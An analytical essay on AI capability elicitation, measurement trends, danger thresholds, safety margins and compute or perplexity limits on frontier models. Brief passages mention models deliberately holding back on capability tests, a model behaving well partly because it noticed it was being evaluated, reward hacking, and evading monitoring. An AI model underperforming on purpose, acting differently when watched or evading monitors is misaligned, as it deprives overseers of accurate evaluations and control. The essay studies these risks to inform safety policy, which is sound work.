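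The $q_i$ are hard to measure when few runs get far enough to test the later ones. An evaluator can start the agent from a prepared halfway point, but *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that the resulting estimates can fail if the prepared state differs from those the agent would reach by itself. A tidy, correct half-finished project is probably easier to continue than one with the agent's own mistakes in it. Choosing the milestones can also be hard because, as Boaz Barak argued on Windows on Theory, people often can't break a hard task into parts until they have solved it.

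Evaluators who know only the average step reliability and the overall success rate can still do a rough check. If steps are independent, overall success can't exceed the average reliability raised to the power of the number of steps, and it reaches that limit only if all steps are equally reliable. In the second example, the average reliability before the search tool is 0.92, which would imply a success rate of about 20% if all steps were equally reliable. The actual rate is 1%, a large enough shortfall to suggest that one or a few steps are blocking the task. The check can miss a blockage if failures tend to occur in the same runs, since that raises overall success.

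### Varying the method by degrees

Some elicitation methods can be scaled up gradually. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, repeated attempts at the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. They also found that the share of solved problems often rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If it did so on this benchmark, each tenfold increase in attempts would have added about 17 points. A developer who went straight from one attempt to 250 would see a 40-point jump, even though the score rises gradually as attempts are added.

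The smooth curve describes the benchmark as a whole. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that progress on each individual problem is faster, with the chance that every attempt fails shrinking exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The benchmark's curve is slower because a few problems have extremely low success rates. Averaging over problems can thus hide differences, just as averaging over steps does.

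A tool has no obvious setting to vary, but an evaluator could vary its reliability by making a chosen share of its calls fail at random. If the tool supplies one missing step, overall success should rise in a straight line with its reliability. If it helps a little at every step, the line should curve upwards. With the numbers in the first example, a check that worked half the time would give a success rate of 26%, compared with 33% on a straight line. Detecting that difference would take several hundred runs, so the test would be practical only for tasks that are inexpensive to run or for larger effects.

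The compute-equivalent gain is useful for a different reason, since the curvature of the metric doesn't affect it. If an ordinary model with twice the training compute would also complete the 20-step task 54% of the time, the scaffold has achieved no more than a modest increase in scale would. In the missing-step case, there may be no ordinary model that matches the scaffold. If scaling perfected the other 19 steps but left the last at 0.02, success could never exceed 2% and average reliability could never exceed 0.951, so the gain would not be finite on either metric. The gain only measures the size of an advance in terms of training compute, though, and a large gain could still come from small improvements at every step.

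### From possible jumps to likely ones

The fourth statement in the argument is true, but it is weak and doesn't depend on the third. Schaeffer and colleagues never denied that language models could have emergent abilities, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal workings. The fact that one explanation for apparent jumps doesn't cover sudden gains is also not evidence that such gains occur.

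A fixed-scale jump may also be small. Many measured elicitation advances were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, or one to two years of growth at recent rates. Other jumps may be foreseeable. Before attempting the full Towers of Hanoi puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's error rate on a sample of moves and used it to choose the number of votes and estimate the cost. This required already having the method and knowing how to divide the puzzle into moves. Someone who knew only that models fail when they attempt the whole puzzle in one go would have had little reason to expect a perfect solution.

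Developers may also have used up the easiest gains. In the first 20-step example, removing 70% of the failures raises success by 42 points. Removing 70% of the remaining failures adds 29 points, and doing so again adds only 11. *Capable but Unreliable* offers a way to estimate how much a given model could still gain from better reliability, which is to run each task three times and count the tasks with both successes and failures. More consistent behaviour could at most turn those into reliable successes. That limit doesn't apply to new tools, which could help with tasks that the model failed all three times.

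A tool can supply a particular missing step only once, but you can't tell from a score near zero how many steps are missing. If two of the 20 steps have a reliability of 0.02 and the rest 0.97, the agent succeeds about once in 4,300 attempts. An advance that raises one of the two steps to 0.97 increases the success rate to 1%, which probably wouldn't show up on a test with 50 tasks. A second advance that does the same for the other step increases it to 54%. Only the second advance would look important, although both improved one step by the same amount.

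## Whether the jumps show in the trend over time

The best-known charts of AI progress look fairly smooth. This does not rule out sudden gains from advances in elicitation, because many small jumps can add up to something close to a straight line.

### How steps add up to a line

Suppose that a capability index rises by 12 points in a year and that the whole rise comes from separate advances. In this invented series, the gain in each two-month period ranges from 0 to 4 points:

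| Months | Gain | Score | Steady rise of 12 points a year | Score if the second gain were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 5–6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 7–8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| 11–12 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The score is never more than one point from the steady line, so the trend would look smooth if the measurements had an error of two or three points. If the second gain were 10 points, the later scores would all be 5 to 7 points above the line but would keep rising at about the old rate. A single large jump therefore raises the trend without much changing its slope, whereas more frequent small advances make it steeper.

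How well this smoothing works depends on how many advances there are and how much they differ in size. If a year brings $n$ independent advances with mean size $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the year's total typically varies, as a share of its mean, by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}$$

When $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, the relative spread is 50% for four advances and 20% for 25. One very large advance can still dominate. Suppose a year had seven advances each worth 1.2 times the training compute, two each worth 2 times and one worth 10 times, roughly the mix Dario Amodei described. The largest would supply 46% of the year's gain on a logarithmic scale.

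Companies adopt new methods at different times, which smooths the average score across companies. A chart of record scores, however, rises by the full amount as soon as one company releases a model that uses a new method. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times after February 2024, that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and that the steps have become smaller and more frequent. This is consistent with smoothing from staggered adoption, but more companies releasing more models would have the same effect.

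### METR's time horizons

METR's trend uses time horizons at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The longest time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days since 2024.

Outside researchers have found similar growth rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), but finds that several growth curves fit the data.

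A new method that doubled the time horizon overnight would put a model 131 days ahead of the trend. A jump of that size could easily go unnoticed on METR's chart, because METR considers its estimates for individual models uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. All models attempt the same tasks, so they share some of that error, and comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable. A lasting tenfold jump would put models 14 months ahead, and nothing that large stands out in the data up to late 2025.

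The arrival of reasoning models is harder to judge. On METR's original tasks, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes (interval 12 to 41) in September 2024, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had one of 9 minutes (interval 4 to 18). The first estimate is more than double the second, but the scale may exaggerate the difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. A small improvement in ability can therefore move a model's time horizon a long way through that range, and both of these estimates fall within it.

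By 2026 there were too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the time-horizon estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If the estimate had kept doubling every 131 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 8 hours. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with no progress, progress on trend, or a twelvefold jump. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

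*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

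The trend would also miss most gains from other companies' scaffolds, although METR's test of Claude Code and Codex suggests it missed little from those two.

### Epoch AI's index and the first reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics alone, using a formula from educational testing. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

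$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The formula allows for the flat ends of the S, where a change in ability barely affects the score. This reduces the distortion from floors and ceilings, but the units still depend on the formula. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

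If reasoning models brought a jump, measured capability should rise abruptly in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's first analysis could not have detected such a jump because it fitted two straight lines that had to meet. It estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

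Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best on three measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index), although some smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

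In Epoch AI's later fit, with data from September 2026, the line for ordinary models was at 132.6 on the day o1-preview came out, and the line for reasoning models was at 137.3. The estimated step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, or four months at the later rate of 14. The size is uncertain, since the 90% prediction intervals run from 127 to 138 for ordinary models and from 133 to 141 for reasoning models.

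Most of the gain since then has come from the steeper slope. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 19 points above where the old line would have been, and the initial step accounts for a quarter of that. The steeper slope could be the result of many smaller advances in post-training, but the index can't separate these from improvements in pretraining.

Two models with the same pretraining give clearer evidence that reasoning models brought a jump on the index, though a fairly modest one. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and R1, its reasoning version, scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain equals just over a year of progress at the old rate. This is broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning models gained as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

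### Several changes at once

Even this jump has no single clear cause. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the length of written reasoning within the same few months. It was also hard to isolate a cause a year later, when many programmers felt that coding agents had suddenly become useful.

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, on the change around December 2025. Kaiser mentions a new harness, some new post-training and new pretrained models, and calls the result "a big jump which is not that easy to pin down". This jump barely shows in the capability trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which set the record on Epoch AI's index that December, scored 155.1, compared with 155.0 on the fitted line. Opus 4.5's time horizon was slightly below what METR's trend would predict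 from GPT-5's. Agents may have become reliable enough to be worth using without any unusual gain in ability, or the improvement may have been in parts of the products that these measures leave out.

When a model and its scaffold help each other, the total gain doesn't divide neatly between them. Here is an invented example:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
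| New model | 30% | 60% |

If the developer changes the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to add 5 points and the model 35. If the developer changes the model first, the model appears to add 10 points and the scaffold 30. Both accounts are correct, and a company that releases the two changes together publishes only the starting score of 20% and the final score of 60%.

The division also shifts over time. McAteer argues that developers keep training models to do what a scaffold used to do, then delete that part of the scaffold. Reasoning between actions, for example, began in 2022 as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it without the prompt. Researchers would have credited the gain to prompting in 2022 but would now credit it to post-training. Developers are still far from training everything scaffolds do into models. In a test McAteer cites, one model's score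 on the same 106 tasks ranged from 52.4 to 76.2 depending on the harness.

Larger-scale attempts to separate the sources of progress give widely varying results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3 per year. Post-training can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two estimates cover different years and use different measures of capability. The later estimate also follows the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and these could learn from the stronger models that got there first.

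Access to a company's internal data is of limited help in explaining a faster trend. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI assistance with the research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. These findings do not separate the effects of elicitation from those of better pretraining. Anthropic also redacted most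 of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What a smooth trend can hide

An average over many tasks can hide a jump in one of them. If an index were the plain average of 40 benchmarks and a model went from 5% to 95% on one, the index would rise by only 2.25 points. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the capabilities index in September 2026, almost exactly what the trend for reasoning models predicted. Yet its best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold was about eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone worried about one dangerous skill would need a separate trend for that skill.

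Charts of this kind usually have one point per model, placed at its release date, so they leave out changes between releases. When OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, there was no new model to plot. If an evaluator later replaced the old score with the new one, the gain would appear at Sol's release date, before anyone had measured it. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in values between records, and its conclusions held.

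A trend line fitted after a jump can also hide it. In the invented series with a gain of 10 points, a forecaster who had expected 12 points a year would have been wrong by up to 7 points. But a straight line fitted afterwards to all six scores rises by about 17 points a year and comes within 4 points of each. Someone who saw only that line might conclude that progress had been steady.

Forecasts made in advance are a better test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jumps. Cotra's forecast, in contrast,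 was too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, and three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours.

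## Undiscovered capability and danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer, regulator or analyst expects severe harm to become feasible. Developers usually test for it before releasing a model. If someone later finds a better elicitation method, the same model can cross the threshold without a new training run that would prompt another test. A company that hosts the model can still restrict access to it, but nobody can recall published or stolen weights.

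Many people could find such a method. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and found that fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. For a model like GPT-4, 0.01% would be about $5,000. A new prompt or scaffold needs no training. Some enhancements, such as connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals, affect only one dangerous skill, so the change might not show up in general benchmark scores.

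A test score is only a lower bound on a model's latent capability. A score below the danger threshold is therefore reassuring only if the elicitation gap, the difference between latent and measured capability, is smaller than the distance from the score to the threshold. The current size of the gap is disputed.

### The dispute over the elicitation gap

In a LessWrong post called *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour argues that existing models have a large overhang, meaning capability that nobody has yet drawn out. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities since found in it. Companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so Alfour expects newer models to have many undiscovered abilities too. If so, a model's latent capability may already be well past a red line by the time a test detects that the model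 has reached it. Alfour thinks safety plans ignore this because people tend to treat unknown risks as if they did not exist.

Several readers disagreed. One thought that the gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already elicited much of the easily accessible capability. This reader conceded that models might still underperform on messy tasks that are hard to check, and suggested a rough bound based on the assumption that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on those tasks as on the kinds it was trained on. Spending far more on inference might give current models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but this would be too expensive for most uses.

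Another reader doubted that even the best scaffold available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model, citing METR's 2024 experiment, in which METR's improvements to a GPT-4 agent added much less than OpenAI's post-training had. A third reader asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. In this reader's experience, models fail at difficult bugs because they aren't intelligent enough, and scaffolds can only partly compensate for that.

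Alfour replied that people know far more about using models than they did three years ago and will know still more in another three. Not being able to name the next method today is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Alfour accepted that the easiest gains had already been made, but argued that a safety test is reliable only if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years. Another participant added that current elicitation methods might work less well on more advanced systems, perhaps because a model holds back, and that testers might mistake this for an ordinary failure.

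One commenter made the question concrete by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. On software bugs, the answer seems to be no. In Guo and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o scored 38.8% with its best scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4, released about a year later, scored 64.9% with its worst. Results on ARC-AGI-3 point the other way. With purpose-built scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above the newer GPT-6 Astra's best result in the standard scaffold, though Sol's scores came from public games that the scaffold designers could study.

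The sceptics are probably right about tasks that companies train for heavily, such as programming. METR's 2026 comparison, which found no significant benefit from Claude Code or Codex, supports them. But dangerous tasks may not be among those. METR pointed out in 2024 that they might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvement. Even the reader who thought the gap had not grown found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models much more useful for developing biological weapons, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they seem. The gap could be small on average but still large for the dangerous skill that a threshold is meant to cover.

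### Eliciting harder before release

Testers can search for undiscovered capability themselves by fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task, giving it good tools and raising its compute budget until the score stops climbing. In 2024, METR allowed its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would need, and their scores had levelled off by that limit. Such a plateau suggests that a larger budget won't help, but it doesn't rule out a gain from a different method.

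Fine-tuning can also miss a capability. If testers train a model on examples of people doing a task and it still does the task badly, they might conclude that it lacks the ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives reasons this could be wrong. The model might do better with a strategy that no human would use, or it might need more examples than the testers have. The essay concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

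Evaluators also often have little time. When METR tested early versions of o1 in 2024, it had about ten days to resolve failures that seemed to have little to do with the models' real ability. Small changes to the scaffold had already raised performance substantially, and many remaining failures looked fixable. METR therefore could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do.

Developers have also written rules about when to test again. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Both companies have since revised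 these documents. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead tied new testing to events such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding a significant feature to an existing model.

Retesting on a fixed schedule works well if elicitation improves steadily, but less well if it improves in jumps. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games within weeks of the model's release, too soon for a three-month or six-month rule to have prompted a new test. An event-based rule could have prompted one, but only if the company considered a change to two memory settings significant enough to count. Such a rule would also miss methods that outsiders discover and don't disclose.

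### Setting a safety margin

METR's suggested safety margin is meant to cover methods that testers can't try because no one has invented them yet. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the capability level that people currently consider hazardous. Neither proposal settles how wide the margin should be.

The compute-equivalent gain offers one way to choose. Let $C_D$ be the training compute at which an ordinary model would reach the dangerous level with today's elicitation, and let $G$ be the largest gain that the developer expects from elicitation before it can test again and act on the result. The developer should then introduce safeguards once a model is as capable as an ordinary one trained with

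$$C_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{C_D}{G}$$

Suppose that the invented 20-step task from the discussion of compute-equivalent gains is dangerous, and that a 36% chance of completing it counts as crossing the threshold. An ordinary model reaches that level with compute $10C$. If the developer expects a gain of 3.3, the trigger is the model trained with $3C$, or with $C$ if the expected gain is 10.

| Largest gain expected, $G$ | Trigger: per-step reliability | Trigger: chance that all 20 steps succeed | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
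|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 0.95 | 36% | 7 |
| 3.3 | 0.88 | 7.8% | 38 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.2% | 259 |

A developer who allows for a tenfold gain has to act when the model completes the task about once in 87 attempts. Such a model would have a 56% chance of failing every attempt on a 50-attempt test, and the testers might report that it was far below the threshold. A margin in percentage points would also be misleading, since a trigger at 26%, 10 points below the threshold, allows for a less than 3.3-fold gain. Measuring reliability at each step solves much of this problem, because a per-step reliability of 0.80 is easy to distinguish from both zero and 0.95.

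The margin also depends on how long it has to last. If elicitation improved by a factor of 4 a year (another invented figure), a company that retested its hosted model every six months would need a margin of 2. Weights that will stay in circulation for three years would need a margin of $4^3 = 64$. These figures assume steady progress. If one new method improved elicitation by a factor of 10 the week after a test, a margin of 2 would immediately be too small. The developer of a hosted model therefore has to allow for the largest plausible single jump, even if the average rate is modest.

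At the rate of ordinary progress that Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold margin means introducing safeguards about seven months earlier, and a 64-fold margin means just over a year. Developers may be reluctant to do that based on uncertain figures. Eli and Joel, in work for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast these gains accumulate but found too little data for a good forecast. They recommend measuring the gains directly on tests of dangerous capabilities, since averages over general benchmarks may not apply.

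No margin of extra training compute is sure to cover a tool that supplies a missing step, because compute alone might never produce the same result. Testers could instead supply the step by hand and see whether the model completes the rest. If a model fails a 20-step task only because it can't look up one figure, testers can give it the figure to see what it could do with a search tool. This requires guessing which steps are missing, but not inventing the tools that would supply them.

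### Thresholds in training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's recent disclosures, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Models above it count as frontier models, and their developers have safety obligations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, but a new prompt, tool or scaffold adds nothing to it.

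Even training that does count toward a compute threshold may add very little to the total. If a developer trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds 1% more in fine-tuning, the total rises to $9.09 \times 10^{25}$, which is still below the threshold. But if the fine-tuning brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs, at least on some tasks, like one trained with $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations without that fine-tuning.

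Better pretraining also weakens these thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far less. Some of these were the most capable models available. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$.

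A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and no choice of prompt can change that amount. If the law uses the threshold only to identify who must carry out tests, it doesn't need to track danger closely, as long as it is low enough to include the models that matter. Models below the threshold may still be dangerous.

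### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of the compute that goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

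A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and published figures usually give its logarithm, which is the loss.

Pachocki believes that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative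 to people. Constantin (2026) summarises their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writing that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity is attractive as a warning sign because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Its trend can change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the later rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. However, the data cover only 13 models, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might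 be an artifact of the measurement, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of emergent abilities.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for elicitation is that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect later changes. The figures reported by 机器之心 show this clearly, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

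| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The loss figures are comparable only within a company. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

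From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which suggests that nearly all the company's progress in between came after pretraining. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may distort that comparison, though not the one between GPT-4o and o3 if they share a tokenizer. Loss can also fall without an equal gain in measured capability. METR found that the improvement in OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index had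 not sped up in 2026 nearly as much as the fall in its loss had.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they end pretraining or using a different training objective. Customers pay for the finished model, so they wouldn't notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant but might struggle to say what counts as cheating in subtler cases.

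The third objection is that a limit on improving pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because of the test. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining carries a risk too, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

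Pachocki, of OpenAI, lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses and also asks for limits based on other measurements. Larsen and colleagues think even a limit on perplexity alone would be worth having, since it would slow progress and could be extended later. But they also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems without breaking the limit. If they are right, then even with a limit on pretraining, a model could suddenly cross one of the most important danger thresholds without any increase in scale.

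They raise a further problem that makes later jumps more likely. While a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't fully use, so capability could rise very quickly if the limit ended or a company broke it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim, made the same objection and prefers limiting the compute available for AI research or delaying the use of new models.

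Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training, including a general capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. These measures would detect the gain from GPT-4o to o3, but the scores would still depend on the test conditions. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in public ones. A limit of 178 would have blocked Fable 5.2 and allowed Astra, though a better configuration might have put Astra over the limit without further training.
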